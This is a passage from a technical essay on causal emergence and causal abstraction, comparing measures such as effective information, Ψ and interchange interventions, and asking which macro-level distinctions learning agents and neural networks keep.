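| c1 to c4, with c3 leaking | C, D | No | 0.73 → 0.89 | Discarded |
| Original chain | A, B | Yes | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.27 → 0.53 |
| Original chain | a1 with b1, a2 with b2 | Yes | 0.53 → 0 | 0.27 → 0 |
| Gas with 40 molecules | Number in first chamber | Yes | 36.3 → 4.0 | 0.91 → 0.75 |

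The two versions of the theory disagree about blocks A and B. Hoel discusses a similar system with eight states in two blocks, and considers it a defect that the old measure finds no emergence there. The coin-like grouping in the fourth row illustrates his complaint that closure identifies valid summaries of a system without showing that they contribute anything causal. But in the gas example, the new score also rejects a level that many people would consider a textbook macro-level.

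Dropping the factor of log₂ n makes the score depend on how finely someone describes the micro-level. The blocks A and B form a two-state chain with a score of 0.53. Splitting each block into two states that behave identically gives the original four-state chain, with a micro-level score of 0.27. Splitting each into 512 such states would give a score of 0.05. The macro-level's gain would then grow from 0.27 to 0.48, although the blocks behave exactly as before. Hoel could reply that the added detail is noise, and that a description including noise deserves a low score. If each state instead always led to itself, the micro-level would score 1 however many states there were, and no macro-level could improve on it.

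That reply leads to a further difficulty, because in classical mechanics every exact state of an isolated gas has one successor and one predecessor. The micro-level therefore already has the maximum score, and causal emergence is impossible. Hoel accepts this, but responds that most causal models in science are very different, because they cover only part of the world and so contain uncertainty about causes and effects.

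The revised theory also no longer identifies a single best level. It follows a path of groupings from the micro-level upwards and credits each step with any increase in the score. The micro-level can now contribute, whereas it was excluded when only the highest-scoring level counted. In one example with eight states, the total score is 0.41, of which the micro-level contributes 0.14 and the final grouping into two blocks contributes 0.18. *Engineering Emergence* (2025), by Abel Jansma and Hoel, extends the method from one path to all possible groupings. In a six-state example described in The Intrinsic Perspective's *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (2025), only the micro-level and four others of the 203 possible groupings contribute anything that finer groupings do not.

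### Comparing the whole with its parts

Since no macro variable can predict more than the full micro-level state when the weights match, a theory that uses mutual information needs something else to compare it with. Rosas, Pedro Mediano and their co-authors compare it with the individual parts of the system in *Reconciling emergences* (2020). The macro variable V can be any feature of the system and need not come from a prior coarse-graining of its states. Their simplest measure is Ψ, the score that *Invariance before structure* uses. In symbols,

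Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ; V′)

where V′ is the next value of V, and each Xⱼ is the present value of one part, such as one unit in a network.

To apply it to the original chain, we must specify the parts. Suppose lights display the chain's current state, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and V is the current block. V carries 0.53 bits about the next block whichever code the lights use, but Ψ depends on the code.

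| Code for a1, a2, b1, b2 | What each light carries about the next block | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 11, 01, 10 | Nothing | 0.53 |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0.53 bits for the first light, nothing for the second | 0 |
| 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 | 0.17 bits for each of the four lights | −0.16 |

In the first code, the lights match in A and differ in B, so the block can be identified only by comparing the two. In the second, one light shows the block. The transition probabilities are the same in all three cases, so Ψ describes a system together with a way of dividing it into parts.

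A fuller theory, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), builds on a method that Paul Williams and Randall Beer published in 2010. Their method sorts the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from any of the sources, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several together. ΦID applies this sorting to the information that a system's parts carry about the system's future, and it distinguishes the parts both in the present and in the future. In this theory, a macro variable is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries alone.

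Such information can be about the future of a single part. This is called downward causation in the theory. For example, suppose light 1 comes on with probability 0.9 if the two lights match now and 0.1 if they differ, while light 2 is random. Knowing whether the lights match gives 0.53 bits of information about the next state of light 1, while knowing the state of only one light gives none. In causal decoupling, the whole predicts a feature of the whole but nothing about any single part. In the first code in the table, for example, lights that match now will probably match next time, but each is as likely to be on as off.

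### What Ψ misses

A positive Ψ guarantees emergence in this sense, because the sum in the formula includes all the information that each part carries about V′, and counts it more than once if several parts share it. If V carries more information about V′ than that sum, some of that information must be absent from every part taken alone.

The converse fails, because Ψ can be zero even when the whole predicts something that the parts do not. In the example of downward causation, light 2 is random, so whether the lights match now doesn't help predict whether they will match next, and Ψ is zero. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this failure among the method's limitations, and also notes that someone has to supply the macro variable beforehand.

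Double counting is a more serious problem in practice. Suppose a system contains the two lights in the first code, plus ten more that all show the state of a separate two-state chain, which also switches with probability 0.1. Let V record both the block and the state of the separate chain. V carries 1.06 bits about its own future. Each of the ten lights carries the same 0.53 bits about that future, so the formula subtracts them ten times, for a total of 5.31 bits, and Ψ is −4.25. The emergent relation between the first two lights is still there, but the repeated subtraction hides it.

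This is why Ψ is usually negative in large networks, whose units tend to be correlated. A macro variable with two values can carry at most 1 bit about its future. If each of 1,000 units carries just 0.01 bits about that future, the sum is 10 bits and Ψ is at most −9. A negative value is therefore almost no evidence of whether a large network has emergent structure.

The full decomposition avoids double counting by separating out the redundant information, but it quickly becomes unmanageable, with 16 terms for two parts and 324 for three. It also requires a definition of redundancy, which researchers have not agreed on. Suppose two unrelated lights never change. Together they carry 2 bits about their future, 1 bit each. Under Williams and Beer's original definition, 1 bit of this is redundant because each light provides the same amount of information. For the terms to add up to 2 bits, another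 bit must then be synergistic, so the pair appears capable of emergence. Under other definitions, which require the lights to carry the same information and not just the same amount, there is no redundancy or synergy.

Although these measures use terms like "downward causation", they concern prediction, because *Reconciling emergences* interprets causality in the Granger sense when the data are observational. Suppose the two lights don't influence each other or their own future, and a hidden switch makes them match when it is on and differ when it is off. If the switch changes position with probability 0.1 at each step, the record looks exactly like that of the first code, and Ψ is again 0.53. But forcing the lights to match would not affect what they did next.

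Hoel makes a related criticism of mutual information, which is that it depends on how varied the data are. If a two-state system never changes state, its present state carries 1 bit of information about the next when it starts in each state half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it starts in the same state 99 times out of 100. Effective information is 1 bit in both cases, because the experimenter decides how often to set each state. Ψ has the advantage that researchers can calculate it from recordings of systems they can't intervene on.

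### Which claims about learners survive

The claim that agents learn the level with the most causal power has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure. If an agent learned to track A and B in the original chain, effective information would be equal at the two levels, the revised score would be higher at the macro-level, and Ψ could be positive, zero or negative depending on how the agent's sensors encoded the state. The choice of measure would not change what the agent could predict or control.

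The claim that agents learn closed levels is less vulnerable to this objection. Whether a grouping is strongly lumpable depends only on the transition table, so Hoel and Aaronson could agree about it without agreeing on any weights. Any of the measures above might exclude closed but useless levels such as the coin-like grouping, but so might the agent's task.

Another version of the claim takes the weights from the agent's own behaviour, which determines how often it intervenes on each state. A transition table does not specify this, which is why the weights are disputed. An agent that puts the system with states c1 to c4 into C half the time and D half the time obtains 1 bit about the next block, whether it keeps a table of states or a table of blocks. But the table of blocks is smaller and quicker to learn. In 120 trials, the agent would see the effects of C and D 60 times each, but those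 of c1, c2 and c3 only about 20 times each. If the grouping is sound, the table of blocks has this advantage on any measure.

The agent's situation can also supply the micro-level, as the finest distinctions its sensors make, and the time step, as the interval between its decisions. Emergence in this sense is relative to the agent, but it is still a matter of fact that experimenters can investigate. Defining emergence this way also avoids the problem of the deterministic gas, since an agent that can't see every molecule faces real uncertainty whatever the underlying physics.

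Ψ gives less support to the view that agents learn macro-level models. A positive value means that each part alone gives little information about the macro variable, which could make the variable harder to discover. A learner that examined each light separately would find nothing that predicted the next block under the first code, but would find the block immediately under the second, where Ψ is zero.

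Even if the weights, the micro-level and the time step all come from the agent, the formulas can still give conflicting results, as effective information and the revised score do for A and B. An experimenter testing whether agents learn causally emergent levels therefore has to choose the formula before looking at what the agent has learned. Otherwise, many different coarse representations could count as a success on one measure or another.

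## When a representation inside a network is a causal abstraction

The four views partly disagree because they set different standards for having a causal model. Richens and Everitt require only that an observer could work the model out from an agent's decisions. Vafa and colleagues ask whether a network's predictions fit one underlying state. Both standards concern behaviour, and a large enough lookup table could meet either. The theory of causal abstraction provides a standard for the inside of a network. It grew out of the more general question of when a macro-level causal model and a micro-level one describe the same system.

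### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose someone forces the original four-state chain into a1, and we want the probability that it will be in block B after the next step. We can add the micro-level table's probabilities for b1 and b2, which are 0.05 each. Or we can translate "force the chain into a1" as "put the chain in A" and then use the two-state table for the blocks. Both methods give 0.1, and they agree whichever state we start from. They disagree in the variant chain, where a1 and a2 have different chances of leaving the block.

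Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this requirement into a definition with two maps. The map τ (tau) sends micro-level states to macro-level states, and ω (omega) sends micro-level interventions to macro-level interventions. The macro-level model is an exact transformation of the micro-level model if, for every allowed intervention i,

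τ(P_micro[do(i)]) = P_macro[do(ω(i))]

The left side is the result of intervening and then coarse-graining, while the right side comes from coarse-graining the intervention and then carrying it out in the macro-level model. Every macro-level intervention must also correspond to at least one micro-level intervention, so that someone could perform it. If one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, their macro-level versions must be related in the same way.

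If we can force a Markov chain into any of its states, this condition amounts to strong lumpability. But the definition also covers models with many variables and includes the list of allowed interventions in the model.

### Total cholesterol

Doctors once thought total cholesterol was important in determining the risk of heart disease. Some experiments with diets that raised it found more heart disease, and others found less. Rubenstein and colleagues explain the conflict by pointing out that total cholesterol is a sum. In their simplified account, one part (LDL) raises the risk and another (HDL) lowers it.

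An invented formula illustrates the problem. It sets a patient's risk score at 10 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL. A patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 170 and a score of 12. Three diets each raise the total to 190.

| Diet | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises LDL only | 140 | 50 | 190 | 14 |
| Raises HDL only | 120 | 70 | 190 | 8 |
| Raises LDL and HDL in a ratio of 3 to 1 | 135 | 55 | 190 | 12.5 |

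"Set total cholesterol to 190" therefore has no single effect, and no model containing only the total and the risk can correctly predict the risk for all three diets. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) describes the same difficulty in terms of equations. The parts determine the total, so setting the total to a new value contradicts the equations for the parts unless we disconnect at least one part from its equation. We have to choose which parts to disconnect, and each choice is a different intervention.

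Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, extend the example to a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated. They argue that neither a model in which total cholesterol causes the disease nor one in which the disease causes total cholesterol correctly predicts the effects of interventions. A learner could find a reliable correlation between two macro-level variables even though no causal model of those variables is correct.

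One remedy is to track LDL and HDL separately, and another is to restrict the interventions. If the only available diets were of the third kind, this patient's total cholesterol would determine both LDL and HDL, and raising the total by 20 would always raise the score by 0.5. Total cholesterol would then be a valid cause of the score for anyone limited to those diets. So whether a variable belongs in an agent's macro-level causal model can depend on what the agent can do.

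### Closing the loopholes

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations can relate models that differ in important ways, partly because different models can give the same probabilities. Suppose a lamp is on if a switch is up and a hidden coin shows heads, or if the switch is down and the coin shows tails. With a fair coin, the lamp is on half the time however the switch is set, so a model in which the switch does nothing gives the same probabilities. With a biased coin, the two models would give different probabilities.

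The other reason is that the definition allows too much freedom in matching interventions. In the gas grill example, suppose the only allowed interventions are turns of the knob, and the macro-level model has no causal links. We could match "turn the knob to 3" with "set the knob to 3, the flame to 3 and the meat to well done". The results would agree, but only because the macro-level intervention sets the flame and the meat directly.

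Beckers and Halpern handle the lamp example by comparing deterministic models, which must match for any probabilities of the outside factors. They handle the grill example by deriving ω from τ, so that a micro-level intervention corresponds to a macro-level one only if both allow the same macro-level states. Turning the knob at the micro level doesn't fix the state of the flame, so it can correspond only to turning the knob at the macro level.

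One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the macro-level variables include the number of votes in favour in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to a macro-level intervention, but fixing one person's vote does not, because the group's total can still vary.

A macro-level model that meets these conditions is a τ-abstraction of the micro-level model. It is a strong τ-abstraction if every intervention on the macro-level variables is allowed, and a strong τ-abstraction is constructive if each macro-level variable is computed from its own separate set of micro-level variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2023) gives the example of a nutrition study that replaces grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories, calculated as 4C + 9F + 4P. Like total cholesterol, calories are a sum whose parts may have different effects. For calories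 to be a cause of body mass, 50 grams of carbohydrate would need to have the same effect on it as about 22 grams of fat, since both contain 200 calories.

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples that it claims are strong but not constructive. John Wentworth had earlier proposed a fluid made of particles as a counterexample in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, his review of Beckers and Halpern's paper. The fluid's density at any point depends on where all the particles are, so the densities at two points don't come from separate sets of particles. He later withdrew the example because it was not a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition covers considerably fewer cases than he had thought. This matters for the view that agents learn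 macro-level models, because fluids are among the most familiar macro-levels in physics.

Exact agreement is also rare, so researchers measure how far the two routes differ. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the largest difference over all allowed interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also allows an average, weighted by how likely each intervention is. In one of its examples, the micro-level model adds whole numbers and the macro-level model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose we round every number down to a multiple of ten. 17 plus 25 is 42, which rounds to 40, but the macro-level model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. Its answer is ten too low whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The largest error is therefore 10, and the average is 4.5 if all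 pairs are equally likely.

The weights can come from how people actually intervene. As a reader commented on Wentworth's review, temperature need not give the right answer when someone freezes half a room and burns the other half.

### Swapping part of a network's activity

A neural network is itself a causal model, in which an equation gives each unit's value in terms of earlier units. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and set these units exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) applies Beckers and Halpern's definitions by treating the network as the micro-level model and a simple algorithm as the macro-level model.

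Geiger and colleagues' standard example is a task with four shapes. The correct answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1) and whether the second pair matches (Y2), then checks whether Y1 equals Y2. They built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Two input units encode each shape. In the first hidden layer, four units correspond to Y1 and four others to Y2.

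An interchange intervention tests this correspondence:

1. Run the network on a base input of pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the network answers "false". The four units for Y2 hold the differences between the codes for a triangle and a square, which are about 1.49, 0, 0 and 0.12.
2. Run it on a source input of square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, and record the same four units. The second pair matches, so all four are at zero.
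3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the four units with the zeros from the source and let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Do the same to the algorithm by running it on the base input with Y2 set to true. Y1 is also true, so the algorithm answers "true".

The network now answers "true" as well, although its input still contains a triangle and a square. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 base-source pairs for each of the two variables and 531,441 ways to replace both at once. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm in every case. When the source and base are always the same, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, so the swaps between different inputs provide the evidence beyond ordinary accuracy.

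In a trained network, a variable is usually spread over many units that also help represent other things. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable. They swap the coordinates for one variable and convert the result back into activations. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation. Geiger and colleagues report that this method can find the two-step algorithm in a network trained on the shapes task.

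### The network's algorithm and the environment's causes

These experiments concern how an algorithm relates to a network. The claim that agents learn macro-level causal models is also about how the network's variables relate to the environment.

| Claim | Micro-level model | Macro-level model | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is an abstraction of the network | The network's units | The algorithm's variables | Activations |
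| The network's variables are an abstraction of the environment | The environment in full detail | The variables the network represents | The environment |

A network can implement an algorithm that is wrong about its environment. Suppose a network learns from patients whose HDL hardly varies, and comes to predict their risk from the sum of LDL and HDL. If we replace one patient's total with another's inside the network, the predicted risk changes exactly as it should for an algorithm that adds the two numbers and looks up the risk. Interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, but the network would still wrongly predict a higher risk after a diet that raises only HDL. More experiments on its activations would not reveal this error, because they only test whether the network follows the algorithm.

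To support the second claim, experimenters have to intervene on the environment. They should carry out the same macro-level intervention in several micro-level ways and check that the later macro-level effects are the same. The network's variable should then take the same value each time, and its predictions should match what happens. This is easy in a simulated chain, because the experimenters can force the chain into a1 and then into a2.

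Real environments are much harder because, as Xia and Bareinboim note, the true micro-level model is almost never available. Their method trains a network to be a macro-level causal model, but the researcher has to supply some of the causal structure because observations alone are generally not enough. A learner that can run its own experiments may need less help.

The second claim does not imply the first either, because a network's later layers might ignore the variables it represents.

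### Whether any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a match between a network and an algorithm is uninformative if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that each layer's activations still identify the input, and that for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer would produce that output. The network must also have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for interventions that use values the network produces on real inputs.

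The proof relies on an alignment map that is complicated enough. If the activations identify the input, such a map can calculate any variable of any algorithm from them. After a swap, it can also find activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The experimenter then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model must complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second name. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear alignment maps, untrained models of every size reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, although they couldn't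 do the task. For the shapes task, accuracy in untrained networks was over 80 per cent.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map was nearly perfect from the start. But this restriction is justified only if networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues worry that it would rule out meaningful structures, such as the non-linear "onion" representations that Geiger and other co-authors found in simple recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can supply part of the answer.

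A second reply is to test whether the map generalises, since the proof doesn't establish whether anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. This check is useful but incomplete, because their maps did generalise to new inputs in the other experiments.

Training also reduced how complex a map had to be. In the largest model, maps with one or two layers failed early in training but eventually worked perfectly. Given the theorem, this kind of comparison is stronger evidence than a single high score, because if the same simple family of maps works on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, training must have changed how the network stores the variable. With unrestricted maps, the experiment also could not show which level of description the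 network had learned, because the network could match both an algorithm that tracks blocks and one that tracks exact states.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a task whose relevant variables are known exactly. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), with at least 20 types of bracket. The depth is the number of brackets still open, which in this example goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, a network needs to know the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

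Probes predicted the depth from the activations, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. They also predicted, less accurately, the distance between two brackets in the nested structure. The experimenters then removed the activation directions that encoded these variables and measured accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

| What the experimenters removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
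|---|---|
| The direction for depth | 0 |
| The two main directions for distance | 0 |
| Two random directions | −20 |
| Attention from the closing bracket to its partner | −97 |
| Attention to a random earlier position | −1 |

A transformer uses attention to bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on attention to the matching bracket, and that a variable can be readable without being used.

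The conclusion about depth is less secure than it looks in the table. Depth is a closed macro-level of the process that generated the brackets, because the chance that the next bracket opens or closes depends only on the current depth, which also determines whether a bracket can close and whether one must. But the accuracy score covers only places where a bracket does close, and there the network has to choose the bracket's type. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the networks use depth to predict when brackets close.

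Another test by Sharma and colleagues complicates their conclusion. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that control attention, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from a normal level of at least 0.98. They give no figure for random directions in this test, but they accept that the attention mechanism probably uses the information the probes found. The difference may arise because the probes read the activations at the end of the network, after the attention computation.

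Networks can also solve the task in different ways. One network, trained from a different random start, did the matching in its first layer, while the others did it in the second. If removing a variable in one place has no effect, the network may still use it elsewhere. To show that a variable is unused, experimenters need to intervene at several points and score the outputs for which the variable matters.

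### What a convincing demonstration would need

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a related standard for language models. It argues that a new ability is not enough to show emergence, and that researchers should look for coarse-grained mechanisms inside the model. Interchange interventions are one way to look for them. But such a mechanism could still misrepresent the environment, as the cholesterol network does, so a claim that a network has learned a macro-level causal model needs evidence that the mechanism exists and that it represents the environment correctly. For a network trained on the four-state chain, a convincing demonstration would have to pass five tests.

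1. Forcing the chain into a1 or a2 has the same effect on later blocks, so that "put the chain in A" is a well-defined intervention.
2. The experimenter chooses a simple family of alignment maps in advance, fits the map on some sequences and tests it on sequences of a different kind. The same procedure does much worse on an untrained network.
3. Swapping the stored block between two sequences changes the network's predictions for several steps ahead, in the way that the two-state table requires. A test of only the next step could not rule out a grouping like the one by legal moves, which does not determine its own future.
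4. The network does not also keep a1 and a2 apart. A network that tracked the exact state could pass the first three tests, because the exact state determines the block. The experimenter should therefore try to find the exact state with the same maps, and check whether swapping it within a block changes anything.
5. When something outside the chain forces it into a block, the network's predictions are still right, including for kinds of intervention that were not in its training data.

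## How memory, reward and intervention decide which distinctions an agent keeps

Suppose an environment consists of a slow bit, S, which flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and a fast bit, F, which flips with probability 0.98. The bits are independent, so each is a closed macro-level. A learner sees both bits but can carry only one bit of memory from each step to the next.

The learner should keep F if its score depends on how well it predicts the environment, and S if it is rewarded only for guessing the next value of S.

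| What the learner keeps | Information about the future (bits) | Correct guesses of the next S |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.86 | 50% |
| S | 0.53 | 90% |
| Whether S and F are equal | 0.48 | 50% |

All three rows describe closed levels, and each requires one bit of memory. So even if limited memory pushes a learner towards closed levels, closure alone does not determine which one it learns. Slowness does not determine it either. The fast bit is more predictable here, although the macaques' signals of subordination predicted well partly because they changed slowly. A learner scored on predicting both bits would switch to S only if the score weighted S more than about 1.6 times as heavily as F.

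### Putting a price on memory

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, replaces a fixed limit on memory with a price. Applied to prediction, it looks for the summary M of the past that maximises

I(M; future) − λ I(M; past)

where λ is the price of each bit that M keeps about the past. If λ is 1 or more, remembering never pays, because M cannot carry more information about the future than it holds about the past. As λ approaches zero, the best summary approaches the causal states, which keep everything that helps prediction and nothing else.

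Between these extremes, the learner gives up some distinctions before others. For a bit that flips with probability p, storing any information is worthwhile only when λ is below (1 − 2p)², which is 0.92 for F and 0.64 for S. At λ = 0.7, the learner keeps a slightly noisy copy of F and nothing about S.

The formula has no term for closure, and the best summary need not be closed. The blocks of the variant four-state chain are not causally closed, but a learner with one bit of memory predicts best by remembering the block. This gives it 0.53 bits of information about the future, while the best alternative, remembering only whether the chain is in one particular state, gives 0.27 bits. Remembering the exact state would give slightly more information than the block does, but one bit can't store it.

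### Abstractions that start from the reward

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has its own ways of merging states. One of the strictest is bisimulation. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, define it for any model that takes in actions and produces outcomes, where an outcome can be an observation, a reward or both. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action,

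- both give each outcome the same probability
- both have the same probability of moving into each group.

The second condition is lumpability, which must hold in each action's transition table. If the only outcome in the two-bit environment is the reward for guessing the next S, the four combinations of S and F merge into two groups, one for each value of S. If the agent's observations of F also count as outcomes, all four combinations stay separate.

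Bisimulation always produces a closed level, but the choice of outcomes determines which one. Suppose the agent receives a reward whenever the variant chain is in block B. States a1 and a2 earn the same reward, but bisimulation keeps them apart because they have different chances of reaching B. The rewards determine which distinctions the agent starts with, and the dynamics determine what else it has to track to predict its rewards exactly. Shalizi and Moore described scientists arriving at macro-level variables in much the same way.

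An agent that can tolerate errors could merge states like a1 and a2 when the probabilities of leaving them are close. Looser versions of bisimulation allow such merges, although Rosas and colleagues note that they distort the model's predictions.

Value equivalence permits a much cruder model. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, and a model is value-equivalent to the environment if planning with either gives the same values. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, follows this approach. It trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not to reconstruct the board or screen.

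Such a model can describe the effects of actions incorrectly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. A model in which the action always leads to a state worth 1 gives it the same expected value, so an agent that maximises expected reward makes the same choices. But the model predicts the wrong next state every time. If the better state later becomes worth 10, the action's true value rises to 5, and the model does not reflect this because it does not contain that state. An agent that has to plan for many rewards cannot rely on expected values happening to match. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' theorem that competence at a wide enough range of goals requires accurate transition probabilities.

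There is some evidence that these choices matter in practice. In *Modeling what Matters*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Freed (2026) says that agents which learn a model typically train it on an objective that doesn't match the task. The one-bit learner has this problem if it trains on prediction but earns its reward from S. Freed developed a method that keeps the features relevant to the task and ignores other details, and reports strong results on control problems with many distractions. Another of Freed's methods detects when a learned model has stopped improving the agent's decisions, and then learns without it.

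These results support the idea that an agent with limited capacity benefits from keeping what its task requires. They are weaker evidence of what agents do by default, because Freed designed the training objectives to produce abstractions. Good performance also does not show that the features an agent keeps form a closed level.

### The smallest model an agent can run

Rosas and colleagues ask how much of a world model could be removed without the agent ever being able to notice. Their motivation is that developers may want to test AI agents in simulated environments, and detailed simulations are expensive. The answer depends on the agent's interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. If two models have the same interface, the agent cannot distinguish them, however intelligent it is.

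One example from Rosas and colleagues is a robot handling a deck of cards with 13! (about 6.2 billion) possible orders. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. They propose a model that counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² states.

This count is enough to predict the next colour during the first pass through the deck. But if the robot keeps moving cards to the bottom, the fourteenth card it sees is the first one again, so a robot that remembered the order of the colours could predict every colour from then on. A model with no loss must therefore record that order, which takes at most 16,383 states. This is a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion, but about a hundred times as many as the count needs.

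Rosas and colleagues prove that the ε-transducer is the unique smallest model among those whose states contain only information from the past. It extends the ε-machine to environments that respond to actions. It treats two histories as the same state if they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. Using bisimulation to merge equivalent states reduces any other model of this kind to the ε-transducer.

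A model that an agent cannot track in real time can be smaller than one it can. Suppose a machine produces either endless heads or endless tails, with equal probability. Simulating it takes only two states, one for heads and one for tails. An observer tracking the machine needs a third state, because before the first toss it does not know whether the machine will produce heads or tails. The smallest models may contain negative "probabilities". They give correct predictions for the outcomes, but nobody can run them as simulations or easily interpret their states.

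The ε-transducer sets a limit on lossless compression, but compression that is good enough for a task can use fewer states. In the two-bit environment, an agent that observes both bits needs all four states to predict everything it will see. The one-bit learner has too few states to do this, so its objective determines whether it loses S or F.

### When a model describes the agent's habits

An agent's own behaviour can also reduce what it needs to know. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how the environment responds to any actions from a model of how a particular agent and its environment behave together.

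Their example is a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a random value, and another holds it fixed. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose 10 per cent of readings are wrong. If the first reading after a reset is a 1, the agent can be 90 per cent sure that the bit is 1. If it then holds the bit and reads another 1, it can be 98.8 per cent sure, and after a third 1, 99.9 per cent. The agent can keep holding the bit and collecting readings indefinitely, so a model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states.

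Now suppose the agent always holds the bit once or twice after a reset, then resets it again. It never collects more than three readings of the same bit, and the agent and environment together have only five causal states. A model of the environment restricted to the actions this agent takes also has five states, plus one for actions the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues prove that, apart from that extra state, a restricted model never needs more states than the joint process.

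The restricted model is small because it leaves out most of what the agent could do. For example, it doesn't predict what would happen if the agent held the bit ten times. It therefore gives the effects of some interventions but is not a full causal model of the environment. A researcher who found those five states in a trained network could easily mistake the agent's routine for a macro-level of the environment. To distinguish the two, the researcher could make the agent take an unfamiliar action and check whether the agent's predictions were still correct. The results of Baltieri and colleagues are theoretical, so they show that this mistake is possible but not how often it would occur.

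### When computation is scarce

A learner can also lack the computing power to use what it remembers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much structure such a learner can find. Among models that run within a given time limit, it selects the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever the model fails to predict. Epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") is the amount of information in that model. The rest of the description looks random to this learner. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss.

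One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns, such as gliders, move across the grid, and others stay still or oscillate. A learner with enough computing power can predict the distant future by applying the rule over and over, while a learner without it can instead identify the patterns and learn how they move and collide.

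Finzi and colleagues tested a simpler system, rule 54, in which each cell in a row takes its next value from its own current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row after many steps, either directly or by working through the steps in between. With little computation, the direct method worked better, and the measured epiplexity rose as they allowed more computation. Past a certain point, the step-by-step method suddenly worked better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had learned the simple rule.

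This complicates the claim that macro-level models take fewer resources. In the gas with two chambers, counting molecules takes far fewer states than tracking each one. But a catalogue of gliders and their collisions, though it saves computation, takes more information to specify than the rule that produces them. The experiment also suggests that a learner may abandon the macro-level once it has enough computation to simulate the micro-level. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where exact simulation is usually infeasible and more computation should reveal more structure.

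The loss curves show how much structure a network has learned, but not what that structure is. Given how rule 54 behaves, a reasonable guess is that the direct networks learned about gliders. To confirm this, researchers would need to look for gliders in the activations and intervene on them.

The order of the data can also affect what a network retains. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games, giving either the moves or the board first. Epiplexity was higher when the board came first. After further training, both were equally good at chess puzzles, but the networks that had seen the board first were significantly better at evaluating positions. Finzi and colleagues suggest that working out the moves from the board required a richer representation of the board. If so, changing the prediction task led the networks to keep different distinctions from the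 same games.

### What acting adds to watching

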